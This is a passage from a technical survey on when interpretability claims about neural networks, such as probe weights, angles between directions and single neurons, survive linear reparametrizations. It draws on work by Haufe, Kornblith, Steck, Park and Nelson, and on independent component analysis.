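| First principal component | Can point along any direction we choose |

The last row holds because, if the activations vary in all d dimensions, a linear map can turn any direction into the first principal component without changing the network's outputs. The map first gives the activations a variance of 1 in every direction (this is called whitening). It then stretches the space along the image of the chosen direction, which now has the most variance.

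### Linear properties that equivalent language models share

In many language models, the difference between the readout vectors of "easy" and "easiest" is roughly parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues asked whether a property like this, if it holds in one model, must hold in every model with the same next-token probabilities.

In this example, the two readout differences are parallel either in all the equivalent models or in none. The dot product of f(x) with g(easiest) − g(easy) is the logarithm of p(easiest|x)/p(easy|x), which depends only on the predictions and so is the same in every equivalent model. If the two differences are parallel, the log ratio for one pair of words is a constant multiple of the log ratio for the other pair in every context x. Conversely, if the log ratios are proportional in every context and the activations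 span the space, the differences are parallel.

Without the diversity condition, this is true only of the parts of the readout differences that can affect the probabilities. The remaining parts can point in any direction, so two differences can be parallel in one model and not in an equivalent one.

The main theorem concerns a property called *relational linearity*. Take a text x and a question q, such as "Is the text written in English?", and let xq be the text followed by the question. In the simplest case, a model represents the question linearly if there are a matrix B and a vector c such that

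f(xq) = Bf(x) + c for every text x.

A linear probe on f(x) can then predict how the model would answer the question before anyone asks it. The score of an answer y after the question is g(y)·f(xq) = (Bᵀg(y))·f(x) + g(y)·c, so the probe's weights for that answer are Bᵀg(y) and its constant term is g(y)·c. The probe predicts the model's own answer, which may be wrong.

Under diversity, if a second model has f′ = Af, then f′(xq) = A(Bf(x) + c) = (ABA⁻¹)f′(x) + Ac, so the second model also represents the question linearly, with ABA⁻¹ in place of B.

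The full theorem drops the diversity condition and requires the linear relation only for some readout differences, such as g(yes) − g(no). For a readout difference r, the relation is

r·f(xq) = (Bᵀr)·f(x) + r·c.

Marconato and colleagues require the vector r to lie in the effective part of the readout space and Bᵀr to lie in the effective part of the activation space. Equivalent models agree on both effective parts up to invertible linear maps that preserve dot products, so both sides of the equation carry over from one model to another. Under diversity, each effective part is the whole of its space, so both conditions hold automatically.

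A two-neuron example shows why the second condition matters. Suppose every readout difference is a multiple of (1,0), so predictions depend only on the first neuron, and suppose the first neuron's value after the question always equals the second neuron's value before it. The relation is linear, but Bᵀr points along the second neuron, which has no effect on the prediction for x. Another model could store the cube of the second neuron's value and still make the same predictions for every text, with or without the question. The answer would then depend on the cube root of the stored value, which is not a linear function. An exact linear probe that reads information the output layer ignores can therefore exist in one model but not in another with the same outputs.

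The theorem does not establish whether any model has these properties. Marconato and colleagues also point to evidence that trained models are more regular than the theorem requires. Several studies have plotted activations or readout vectors along their first few principal components and found parallel differences. Large arbitrary components outside the effective parts would dominate the principal components and hide this pattern, so such components are probably small in those models. The chosen d may have happened to satisfy diversity, or training or the architecture may favour some equivalent models over others. The theorem is consistent with all of these explanations.

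### A probe's weights are not the direction in which activations move

Suppose a property s affects only the first neuron, but a distractor z affects both, so the activation is (s + z, z). The probe w = (1,−1) recovers s perfectly. Its two weights have equal magnitude, yet the second neuron by itself contains no information about s. Increasing s by 1 moves the activation by (1,0).

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) used this example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, with the channels of a brain recording as the "neurons". They warn that a surgeon who relied on classifier weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. They call w a *filter*, and they call the direction in which the signal moves the recording a *pattern*. A filter has to pick up the signal and cancel the noise, so its weights depend on both.

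Their second example has correlated noise. Two classes have mean activations (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and within each class the noise has the covariance matrix

Σ = [[1.02, −0.30], [−0.30, 0.15]].

The class means differ only in the first neuron. A probe that reads only that neuron has a noise variance of 1.02 and classifies about 93 percent of inputs correctly. But when noise pushes the first neuron up, it tends to push the second one down, so adding some of the second neuron cancels part of the noise. The best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹ times the difference between the class means, which gives (1,2). The second neuron therefore gets twice the weight of the first, even though its mean is the same in both classes. The distance between the class means is still 3 along this readout, but the noise variance falls to 1.02 − 1.20 + 0.60 = 0.42, and accuracy rises to about 99 percent.

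To recover the pattern, Haufe and colleagues write the activation as h = aŝ + ε, where ŝ = wᵀh is the probe's score and ε is whatever remains, uncorrelated with the score. (Here h and ŝ have mean zero.) Taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ gives

a = Σₕw / (wᵀΣₕw),

where Σₕ is the covariance of all the activations, including the difference between the classes. In the example, Σₕ is [[3.27, −0.30], [−0.30, 0.15]], so Σₕw = (2.67, 0) and a = (1,0), as it should be.

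This formula uses the data as well as the readout vector to produce an activation vector. It is therefore consistent with the proof by Yao and colleagues that, under GL(d), only the trivial formula can turn a readout vector into an activation vector without the data. When activations change by A, their covariance becomes AΣₕAᵀ, so the numerator becomes AΣₕAᵀA⁻ᵀw = AΣₕw, while the denominator, which is the variance of the score, stays the same. Under the shear, the weights change from (1,2) to (1,1), but the pattern is (1,0) both before and after. The ratio of a probe's weights on two neurons is therefore not meaningful under GL(d), even when the pattern is the same in both coordinate systems.

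Haufe and colleagues tested the formula on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, in which a strong distractor partly overlapped with the signal. The weights of an ordinary logistic classifier had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalizing large weights raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty. The patterns recovered with the formula reached 0.96 to 0.99. The simulated data followed a linear model with independent signal and noise, which is the case the formula suits best.

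For an unpenalized least-squares probe, the recovered pattern is proportional to the covariance of each neuron with the label. With two classes, this covariance is proportional to the difference between the class means, so the probe adds nothing to the estimate of the direction. The pattern also includes anything that correlates with the label, so if the true sentences in a dataset are longer than the false ones, the pattern for truth will contain some of the direction for length.

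### Probes with a penalty

A probe carries over exactly to new coordinates if the researcher chooses its weights only by how well they fit the labels. But researchers often add a *ridge penalty*, λ times the squared length of w, to keep the probe from fitting noise. In the new coordinates, the same probe has weights A⁻ᵀw, with squared length wᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹w. This equals the old squared length for every w only if A is orthogonal. Under any other map, the same penalty can select a different probe.

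In the distractor example, rescaling one neuron can reduce the probe's accuracy from 100 percent to chance. Let s be 1 or −1 and z be 2 or −2, with all four combinations equally common, and fit s by minimizing the mean squared error plus a ridge penalty with λ = 0.1. In the original coordinates, the fitted score is proportional to s + 0.02z, which has the right sign for all four inputs. If the second neuron is divided by 10, cancelling z requires a weight ten times as large, which makes the penalty on that weight a hundred times as large. The fitted score becomes proportional to s + 0.71z, and its sign follows z instead of s, so the probe is right for only half of the inputs.

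Reducing λ to 0.01 restores perfect accuracy in the new coordinates, so choosing λ on held-out data helps. It can't always remove the dependence on the coordinates, because adjusting a single number cannot undo a map that stretches some directions more than others. Rescaling each neuron to unit variance before fitting the probe removes the effect of permuting and scaling neurons, but not of maps that mix them. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which researchers use to get probes with few nonzero weights, gives different results even under rotations.

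We could instead penalize the variance of the probe's scores, which is the same in all coordinates. But if we estimate that variance from the training examples, the penalty only shrinks a least-squares probe's weights by a common factor, which does not prevent overfitting. The ridge penalty helps because it favours directions in which the activations vary a lot, and those directions depend on the coordinates.

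Dropping the penalty does not always remove the dependence on input scale. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, point out that gradient descent on a linear model converges fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. The solution therefore still depends on the scale of the inputs if training stops early.

### Layers with more neurons than examples

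Kornblith and colleagues also raise a more basic objection to ignoring all invertible maps. Suppose we record two layers of d neurons each on the same n inputs, with n no larger than d, and each layer's n activation vectors are linearly independent. We can extend each list of n vectors to a basis of the whole space, and some invertible matrix takes the first basis to the second. That matrix maps every input's activation in the first layer to its activation in the second.

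A similarity index that is invariant to invertible linear maps must therefore give both layers the same score against any third layer. This holds even if the second layer consists of random numbers, since random vectors are almost surely independent. The problem also starts well before n falls to d. Two unrelated sets of random activations with d neurons each have a mean squared canonical correlation of about d/n, so 768 neurons and 2,000 inputs would give about 0.38 by chance.

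To test whether this matters in practice, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional image classifiers with the same architecture from different random weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one in the same position. They found the right layer 1.4 percent of the time using mean canonical correlation, 10.6 percent using mean squared canonical correlation, and 99.3 percent using their own index, *linear centered kernel alignment* (CKA). Linear CKA computes the dot products between all pairs of centred activations in each network and compares the two tables, so it is unchanged by rotations, reflections and overall scaling, but not by other linear maps.

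The contrast was much weaker in transformers, where all the compared layers had the same width. All the indexes did reasonably well, and the squared canonical correlation was among the best. The results for image classifiers are good evidence that separately trained networks share more structure than GL(d) preserves, particularly their directions of large variance. They don't show that this extra structure follows from the function a network computes.

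The same argument applies to probes. If n activation vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least n neurons, the equations wᵀhᵢ = yᵢ have a solution for any labels yᵢ, including random ones. Perfect training accuracy in a wide layer is therefore no evidence that the layer represents the property.

Held-out accuracy is evidence, but with fewer examples than neurons it must depend partly on the coordinates. If a training procedure uses only the n labelled activations and is equivariant under every invertible matrix, its probe gives the same score to every new activation h outside their span. Some invertible matrices leave all the training activations unchanged but double h. The training data are then the same, so the procedure returns the same w, and equivariance requires wᵀ(2h) = wᵀh, which gives wᵀh = 0. A probe trained on 1,000 labelled sentences in a layer of 4,096 neurons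 can do better only if its training procedure favours some directions over others, whether through a penalty, early stopping or a rule that picks the shortest w.

One solution is to label many more inputs than there are neurons. If there are too few labels for this, a researcher can estimate the covariance from a large set of unlabelled activations, whiten with it, and then fit a ridge probe. After whitening, two coordinate systems related by any invertible matrix differ only by an orthogonal map. Orthogonal maps don't change the ridge penalty, so the probe's scores are the same in both systems. But whitening also removes the preference for high-variance directions, which may have made the original probe accurate.

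## When angles between directions mean something

The cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v is uᵀv divided by the product of their lengths, and each length is the square root of a dot product. If a change of coordinates A acts on both vectors, their dot product becomes

(Au)ᵀ(Av) = uᵀ(AᵀA)v.

Measuring angles after the change is therefore the same as keeping the old coordinates and replacing the dot product with the *inner product* uᵀMv, where M = AᵀA. An inner product can use any symmetric matrix M for which uᵀMu is positive whenever u is nonzero. Every such M equals AᵀA for some invertible A, so under GL(d) the ordinary dot product is one of infinitely many candidates. Projecting a direction out of the activations also depends on the choice of M.

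If A preserves right angles, it preserves all angles. Two coordinate axes eᵢ and eⱼ stay perpendicular only if the entry Mᵢⱼ is zero. The vectors eᵢ + eⱼ and eᵢ − eⱼ are also perpendicular, and they remain perpendicular only if Mᵢᵢ = Mⱼⱼ. So M must be a multiple of the identity, which makes A an orthogonal map times an overall scale. Even the claim that two features are orthogonal therefore requires identifiability up to O(d) and an overall scale. Yao and colleagues list other measures with the same requirement, including nearest neighbours, angles between subspaces and linear CKA. Lengths and distances also require the overall scale to be fixed.

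Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, counted the independent parameters that determine how the angles can change. After excluding rotations and overall scaling, there are d(d + 1)/2 − 1 of them, or 295,295 for d = 768.

Angles between readout vectors change differently from angles between activation vectors, because the readouts' inner product uses the matrix (AᵀA)⁻¹. In the two-neuron example, the shear that puts the activation vectors 45 degrees apart puts their readouts 135 degrees apart.

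Researchers often care about orthogonality because they want to know whether two features interfere, but they can determine this without measuring an angle between the features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives an example in which the activation vectors for "cat" and "happy" are not perpendicular, yet each feature's probe gives zero on the other feature's vector, so both probes recover their features perfectly.

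The architecture of a transformer rules out meaningful angles in attention, the step that moves information between positions in a text. Each position produces a query vector and a key vector, and the network uses only the dot products of queries with keys. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves those dot products unchanged. Yao and colleagues point out that this can change the angle between two keys without changing the model's function. Their example is KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the cosines between them, and so could discard different tokens in two versions of a model that compute the same function. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to position, which reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it. The same change has no effect on the residual stream, so it gives no reason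 to doubt that angles there are meaningful.

### How far angles can move

Cain changed the coordinates of the image classifiers described earlier without affecting any of their predictions. The angles shifted more when the map used to change the coordinates had a higher *condition number* κ, the ratio of its greatest stretch to its smallest. At κ = 1 the map was orthogonal and the cosines stayed the same. At κ = 20 the cosines on the photographs changed by about 0.08 on average, and 37 percent of images had a different nearest neighbour.

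Some pairs change much more than the average. If a map stretches the first of two coordinates by κ, the perpendicular vectors (1,1) and (1,−1) become (κ,1) and (κ,−1), whose cosine is (κ² − 1)/(κ² + 1). For κ = 20 the cosine is 0.995, so the vectors end up less than six degrees apart.

Training might still favour some of these equivalent networks over others.

### What the training objective fixes

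*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies this question in a recommender system simple enough to solve exactly. The data matrix X has a row for each user and a column for each item, with a 1 wherever the user has consumed the item. The model learns two vectors for each item, aᵢ and bᵢ. A user's vector is the sum of the aᵢ for the items they consumed, and its dot product with bⱼ is the predicted score for item j. If A and B now stand for the matrices with these vectors as rows, the model approximates X by XABᵀ. Practitioners often use the cosine between bᵢ and bⱼ to measure how similar items i and j are.

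Steck and colleagues compared two training objectives, where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries:

1. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
2. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

The first objective depends on A and B only through their product. We can multiply any column of A by a nonzero number and divide the same column of B by it without changing the loss. We can also apply the same rotation to both sets of vectors. Since every invertible matrix is the product of an orthogonal matrix, a diagonal matrix and another orthogonal matrix, these changes together generate all of GL(k), where k is the length of the vectors.

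For example, suppose there are two items and twelve users. Ten users consumed both items, one consumed only the first and one only the second. With λ = 7/3 and k = 2, the best product ABᵀ is [[0.6, 0.3], [0.3, 0.6]], so each item a user consumes adds 0.6 to that item's score and 0.3 to the other's. For any positive t, the following vectors give exactly this product:

a₁ = (0.45/t, 0.15), a₂ = (0.45/t, −0.15), b₁ = (t, 1), b₂ = (t, −1).

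The cosine between b₁ and b₂ is (t² − 1)/(t² + 1). It is −0.8 for t = 1/3, 0 for t = 1 and 0.8 for t = 3, and all three solutions make the same predictions and have the same loss. Steck and colleagues generalize the t = 1 case by proving that when k equals the number of items, one optimal solution gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero.

The second objective penalizes the two factors separately. Suppose a column of XA contributes p to the penalty and the corresponding column of B contributes q. Multiplying the first column by s and dividing the second by s changes their total from p + q to s²p + q/s², which has its minimum at a single positive value of s. The penalty therefore fixes the scale of every column, leaving only rotations and reflections undetermined.

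The cosines are then unique, but they depend on λ. In the two-item example, the second objective gives a cosine of (√21 − 1)/(√21 + 1 − 2λ) for λ between 0 and 1. The cosine is 0.67 at λ = 0.1 and 0.78 at λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, the second dimension disappears and the items become identical. Practitioners usually choose λ to improve predictions, but the value they choose may not give good similarities. Steck and colleagues leave open whether it does.

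The same reasoning applies to weight decay in neural networks, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. If one matrix V produces an activation and the next matrix W multiplies it, with no nonlinear step between them, a change of coordinates A replaces V with AV and W with WA⁻¹. At a minimum of the penalized loss, only an orthogonal A does not raise the penalty (assuming the layer uses all its dimensions). Weight decay is thus one reason separate training runs might agree on angles. But it fixes the angles by favoring small weights, and that preference is not part of the function the network computes. Steck and colleagues expect cosines in deep networks to be even harder to interpret, because different layers may have different penalties.

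Word vectors have the same problem. According to Carrington and colleagues, the objectives of word2vec and GloVe, two widely used methods, depend on the word vectors and context vectors only through their product. Tests of word vectors, however, usually rely on cosines. Some researchers rescale the vectors by a power of the singular values (the strengths of the data's main directions) and tune the power on such tests. This chooses among solutions that fit the text equally well, so one method may look better than another only because of that choice. Carrington and colleagues found that arbitrary diagonal matrices sometimes did better than the singular values.

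### Training with unit-length vectors

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem is measuring angles in a model whose training didn't constrain them. Normalizing vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the free rescaling has already changed their directions. But many contrastive models, such as the image-and-text model CLIP, normalize their vectors before computing the loss. Bouhsine argues that this rules out the free rescaling, because any diagonal matrix other than the identity would change the length of at least one item vector.

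This is false in general, as the two-item example shows. The vectors b₁ = (t, s) and b₂ = (t, −s) both have length 1 when t² + s² = 1. With a₁ = (0.45/t, 0.15/s) and a₂ = (0.45/t, −0.15/s), the predictions are the same as before. The cosine between the items is t² − s², which can still be any number between −1 and 1. The proof omits the case where stretching one coordinate and shrinking another leaves a vector's length unchanged.

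The argument works if there are enough vectors and their directions are varied enough. A change of inner product is described by a symmetric k × k matrix M with k(k + 1)/2 free entries, and each vector b that must keep length 1 imposes one equation, bᵀMb = 1. The identity is the only solution when there are at least as many vectors as free entries and their directions are sufficiently varied, but with fewer vectors there are always other solutions.

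For k = 768 this takes 295,296 vectors. GPT-2 has only about 50,000 tokens, so normalizing only its readout vectors would leave most of the freedom. A contrastive model that normalizes the vectors of millions of images can easily meet the requirement, so Bouhsine is probably right about the models the reply was meant to defend. In those models the cosines have definite values, and the training loss uses them directly to compare inputs.

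### Whitening and the causal inner product

When training has not determined the angles between directions, a researcher can still define an inner product from data. Whitening uses the inner product xᵀMy with M = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations.

Whitened coordinate systems differ only by an orthogonal map, so claims about angles after whitening pass the test under GL(d). But these angles depend on the dataset. Suppose two factors have the activation vectors (1,0) and (0,1), and their strengths have variance 1 and correlation ρ across the inputs. After whitening, the cosine between the two vectors is −ρ. The whitened vectors are therefore perpendicular in a dataset where the factors are uncorrelated and 120 degrees apart in one where the correlation is 0.5, even though the network is the same.

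Whitening also gives weak directions the same weight as strong ones. In the digits network Cain studied, the variances along the principal directions ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretched the weakest direction about 49 times as much as the strongest. A direction that weak may be mostly noise.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis*, proposed an inner product based on meaning instead, for use at the output of a language model. They call two concepts *causally separable* if each can vary freely without the other, as a word's language and its grammatical gender can. Their *causal inner product* is one under which the directions of causally separable concepts are orthogonal. In practice they compute it from the readout vectors γ(y) of the tokens. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critical examination of this work,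 gives the transformation as

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]),

where E[γ] is the mean readout vector and Cov(γ) is the covariance over the vocabulary. The ordinary dot product after this transformation is the causal inner product. For readout directions, it therefore has the matrix Cov(γ)⁻¹.

The formula satisfies the assumption only under a further condition. Let the columns of a matrix G be the readout directions of d separable concepts, and let z be a token's coordinates along them, so that γ = Gz. Then Cov(γ) = G Cov(z) Gᵀ, and the inner products between the concept directions are the entries of

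Gᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ G = Cov(z)⁻¹.

They are zero for every pair of different concepts exactly when the concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. But two concepts can vary freely and still be correlated in a particular model's vocabulary.

Suppose the readout vectors are (0,0) for "he", (1,0) for "she", (0,1) for the French "il" and (1,1) for "elle". Gender and language are uncorrelated across these four words, so their directions are perpendicular under the formula. Deleting "elle" from the vocabulary changes the angle to 60 degrees, even though it doesn't change the relative probabilities of the other three words or the meaning of gender or language.

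For activation vectors, the same choice gives the matrix Cov(γ). Adding u to an activation changes the score of each token y by u·γ(y), and uᵀCov(γ)v is the covariance, across the vocabulary, between the score changes that u and v produce. Two activation directions are thus orthogonal if their effects on the scores are uncorrelated. Steck and colleagues suggest a closely related remedy for recommender systems, which is to compare users by their lists of predicted scores instead of their learned vectors.

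| Inner product | Matrix for activation vectors | Matrix for readout vectors | What the angles depend on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary dot product | I | I | The stored coordinates |
| Whitened activations | Σ⁻¹ | Σ | The dataset |
| Causal, from the formula | Cov(γ) | Cov(γ)⁻¹ | The vocabulary, and the weight given to each token |

The last two can give different angles. A model's predictions give no reason to prefer either, because they stay the same under any invertible change of coordinates at the output. Using either one is therefore a choice, but once a researcher has made it, anyone can compute the angles and get the same answer in any linear coordinates.

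The assumption of orthogonality also limits what the angles can be evidence for. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats a causal inner product near zero as a sign that two concepts are separable. This is partly circular, because the product is based on the assumption that separable concepts are orthogonal. The formula directly measures association across the vocabulary.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the orthogonality found in this line of work appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. Yao and colleagues note that this may be because whitening can produce orthogonality by itself, or because directions in high-dimensional spaces tend to be nearly orthogonal anyway. In 4,096 dimensions, for instance, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016. A small cosine between two concepts is therefore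 informative only if it is smaller than the cosines between concepts that ought to be related.

### Do separate runs agree on angles?

Nelson and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, separately trained networks must have nearly the same angles between directions at an intermediate layer. Let g be the map from that layer to the output. The key condition is that g is *locally bi-Lipschitz* with constant 1 + L, meaning it multiplies the distance between nearby points by a factor between 1/(1 + L) and 1 + L. If L = 0, g preserves these distances exactly.

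Their Theorem 1 assumes that all optimal networks have the same outputs, that each g is smooth and never sends two activations to the same output, and that the activations fill a convex region. Any two versions of f then match up to a rigid motion (a rotation, reflection or shift), with an error of at most

c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where Δ is the diameter of the region and c depends only on the number of dimensions.

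The proof starts from g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)). The map T that applies g and then undoes g′ therefore takes f(x) to f′(x). Each step changes distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so T changes them by a factor of at most (1 + L)². By a known result in geometry, a map that nearly preserves all distances is close to a rigid motion. T cannot be an arbitrary linear map, because stretching the layer along one direction would require g to shrink that direction again, which the bound on L rules out.

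The bound is too loose to guarantee much. In three dimensions c is about 18.8, so the permitted error is smaller than the whole region only if L is below 0.0014. The bound on L must also hold for every optimal network. If the next layer is linear and training includes no penalty, a stretched copy of an optimal network is also optimal, and its L can be as large as we like. The guarantee therefore depends on something ruling out stretched copies. Nelson and colleagues cite evidence that weight decay, normalization and residual connections push networks towards preserving distances, but they acknowledge that the condition is hard to test.

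The theorem's application to language models and classifiers has a further gap. It treats the last hidden layer as the output of g, but equal predictions determine that layer only up to an invertible linear map. The map T then includes this linear map, which can stretch distances by any amount. The theorem applies only if the models' last hidden layers match up to a near-rigid map, or if g outputs the scores and still nearly preserves distances.

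To test the mechanism, Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders on handwritten digits. Each autoencoder compressed a digit to two dimensions and then reconstructed it, and its activation function controlled how much the reconstruction half could distort distances. As the distortion decreased, the error after the best rigid alignment of the pair's compressed representations fell towards zero, even though the reconstructions got worse. This supports the predicted trend well beyond the range where the bound is useful.

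The results for pretrained networks fit the theory less well. For two pairs of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of their input, the average error was 0.109 and 0.104 of the diameter with rigid maps, and 0.036 and 0.048 with linear maps. The theory predicts near-rigid agreement for autoencoders and only linear agreement for the last layer of a language model, but switching from rigid to general linear maps reduced the error far more for the autoencoders than for the two Pythia runs described earlier.

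Some of that gain may be overfitting, because Nelson and colleagues fitted and evaluated the maps on the same data, and a linear map has about twice as many free parameters as a rigid one. The Pythia and ResNet-18 measurements come from the last hidden layer, so they do not test the claim about earlier layers. The errors suggest that many angles roughly recur between runs, but they don't show how far any particular angle varies. Even if a rigid map matched two runs perfectly, claims about single neurons would need a further step, such as the independent component analysis that Nelson and colleagues use to remove the rotation, because a rotation can mix all the neurons.

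## When single neurons mean something: permutation and scaling

Claims about single neurons become meaningful when equivalent versions of a network can differ only by a permutation and scaling of the neurons. Each neuron in one version is then a neuron from the other multiplied by a nonzero number. If a neuron responds only to how red an image is, every equivalent version of the network has a neuron that does too.

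Researchers often describe a neuron by the inputs that activate it most. Multiplying the neuron's activation by a positive number keeps the inputs in the same order, but multiplying by a negative number reverses it, so a neuron that was most active on the reddest images would become least active on them. The description is meaningful once we fix the sign, for example by choosing the one that makes the neuron correlate positively with redness. This problem does not arise in networks with the common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, because only positive scaling is possible there.

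When a neuron's activation grows by some factor, a probe's weight on it shrinks by the same factor, so the neuron's contribution to the score, wᵢhᵢ, stays the same.

| Claim | Effect of permutation with scaling |
| --- | --- |
| Some neuron depends on only one factor | Stays true or false |
| These inputs activate the redness neuron most | Stays true or false once the sign is fixed |
| This neuron is twice as active on one input as on another | Stays true or false |
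| The probe uses only three neurons | Stays true or false |
| One neuron contributes more to the probe's score than another | Stays true or false |
| Neuron 7 is the redness neuron | Can change |
| One neuron is more active than another | Can change |
| The probe has a larger weight on one neuron than on another | Can change |
| Two directions are 60 degrees apart | Can change |

Suppose two neurons have activations of 5 and 2 on some input. If the next step is linear, a reparametrization can multiply the second neuron's activation by 10, which makes it the more active one. Rescaling can also change angles. For example, stretching the first axis tenfold changes the cosine between the vectors (1,1) and (1,−1) from 0 to 0.98. Two directions are sure to stay perpendicular only if no neuron contributes to both.

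Rescaling every neuron to a variance of 1 removes the freedom of scale and leaves only signed permutations. Angles then become meaningful again, but they depend on the dataset, as they do after whitening.

### How independent factors fix a rotation

A language model's predictions determine its last layer only up to GL(d), so we need a further assumption to single out individual axes. The classic assumption is that the factors behind the data are statistically independent. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) models the activations as h = As, where A is an unknown invertible matrix and the factors s₁, …, s_d are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. It then looks for a matrix that undoes A.

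We first whiten the activations. Their covariance is AAᵀ, which we can estimate without knowing A, so we can compute x = (AAᵀ)^(−1/2)h. This gives x = Us, where U = (AAᵀ)^(−1/2)A. Since UUᵀ = (AAᵀ)^(−1/2)AAᵀ(AAᵀ)^(−1/2) = I, the remaining map U is a rotation or reflection.

Covariances cannot determine U, because every rotation of x also has uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) describes ICA as an extension of principal component analysis, which imposes independence only up to second order, that is, only in the covariances. ICA also uses the rest of the distribution.

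For example, let two independent factors each be 1 or −1 with equal probability. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2. These are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever u is √2 or −√2, v must be 0. A rotation by θ gives coordinates whose average fourth power is 1 + sin²(2θ). This is 1 for the original factors and 2 for u and v, compared with 3 for a Gaussian variable with variance 1. Mixing therefore makes the coordinates more like a Gaussian, in line with the central limit theorem. Many ICA algorithms search for the rotation that makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible. Here they would find the multiples of 90 degrees, which only reorder the factors and flip their signs.

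Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give a short proof for factors with smooth densities. In two dimensions, suppose that x is a rotation of s by θ and that x₁ and x₂ are also independent. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the logarithms of the factors' densities. The log density of x is then

ℓ₁(s₁) + ℓ₂(s₂), with s₁ = x₁cos θ + x₂sin θ and s₂ = −x₁sin θ + x₂cos θ.

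Because x₁ and x₂ are independent, this must also equal a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂. Its mixed second derivative is therefore zero:

cos θ sin θ (ℓ₁″(s₁) − ℓ₂″(s₂)) = 0.

Either θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, or ℓ₁″(s₁) equals ℓ₂″(s₂) for all values of the two factors. Since s₁ and s₂ vary independently, the second case requires both second derivatives to be the same constant. Both log densities are then quadratic, so both factors are Gaussian. The proof in d dimensions uses the same derivatives and the uniqueness of eigenvectors.

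Gaussian factors defeat the method completely. The joint density of d independent Gaussian factors with variance 1 is

p(s) = (2π)^(−d/2) exp(−‖s‖²/2).

If the factors s are independent Gaussians with equal variance, their joint density depends only on the length of s, which no rotation changes. Every rotation of the factors therefore has the same distribution, and no amount of data can distinguish the true axes from the others. When the factors are only close to Gaussian, the quantity that ICA maximizes is nearly the same for all rotations, so a finite sample gives a poor estimate of the best one.

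Comon's theorem covers the general case. If the factors are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, any invertible linear map that makes the coordinates independent recovers the factors up to permutation and scaling. As Hyvärinen and colleagues point out, setting the variances to 1 is only a convention, and the factors' real variances remain unknown.

*Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (2024) notes that requiring full independence can be too restrictive, and describes extensions that require only groups of factors to be independent of one another. The position and size of an object might form one such group. But mixing position with size leaves the groups independent, so this weaker assumption cannot separate the two.

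### Independent component analysis on trained networks

Nelson and colleagues extend ICA to networks that agree only approximately. Their Theorem 2 assumes the networks are identifiable up to invertible linear maps, with error at most ε. If we whiten each network's representation and apply ICA, the resulting representations are identifiable up to signed permutations, with error at most Kε + K′ε². The constants K and K′ depend on the size of the activation region, the covariance of the activations, how much the linear maps can stretch space, and the function that ICA maximizes.

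The theorem assumes that ICA has a sharp optimum in every network that is unique up to signed permutations, but it does not require independent factors. Much of the difficulty is in this assumption, since it excludes the Gaussian case. K is inversely proportional to the curvature at the optimum, so the guarantee is weak if the activations are nearly Gaussian.

They tested the prediction on the pairs of pretrained networks described earlier. They ran ICA on each network separately, then matched the resulting coordinates by reordering them and flipping signs. The table compares the remaining error with the error from matching the original neurons in the same way and the error from the best rigid map, which they fitted using both networks. All errors are fractions of the diameter of the activation space.

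| Pair | Original neurons, matched | After ICA, matched | Best rigid map | Share of the gap that ICA closes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 25% |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 59% |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 38% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 40% |

The axes ICA finds recur between runs better than the original neurons do, even though ICA finds them without comparing the networks. But the improvement is small for the language model, and large errors remain in every pair of networks. Whitening removes stretches and ICA then estimates the remaining rotation, so together they could in principle undo any invertible linear map between the networks. The best linear map may therefore be a fairer benchmark than the best rigid one, and against it ICA closes only 19 to 34 percent of the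 gap.

Runs can agree with each other without recovering the true factors. Nelson and colleagues address recovery in their Theorem 3, which requires stronger assumptions. The factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, the autoencoder must reconstruct its inputs perfectly, and the process that turns factors into data must nearly preserve distances. They illustrate the distance condition with an image of a white square. Moving the square slightly to the right changes the same number of pixels wherever it is, so equal movements change the image equally. Enlarging the square changes more pixels when it is already large, so size satisfies the condition only approximately.

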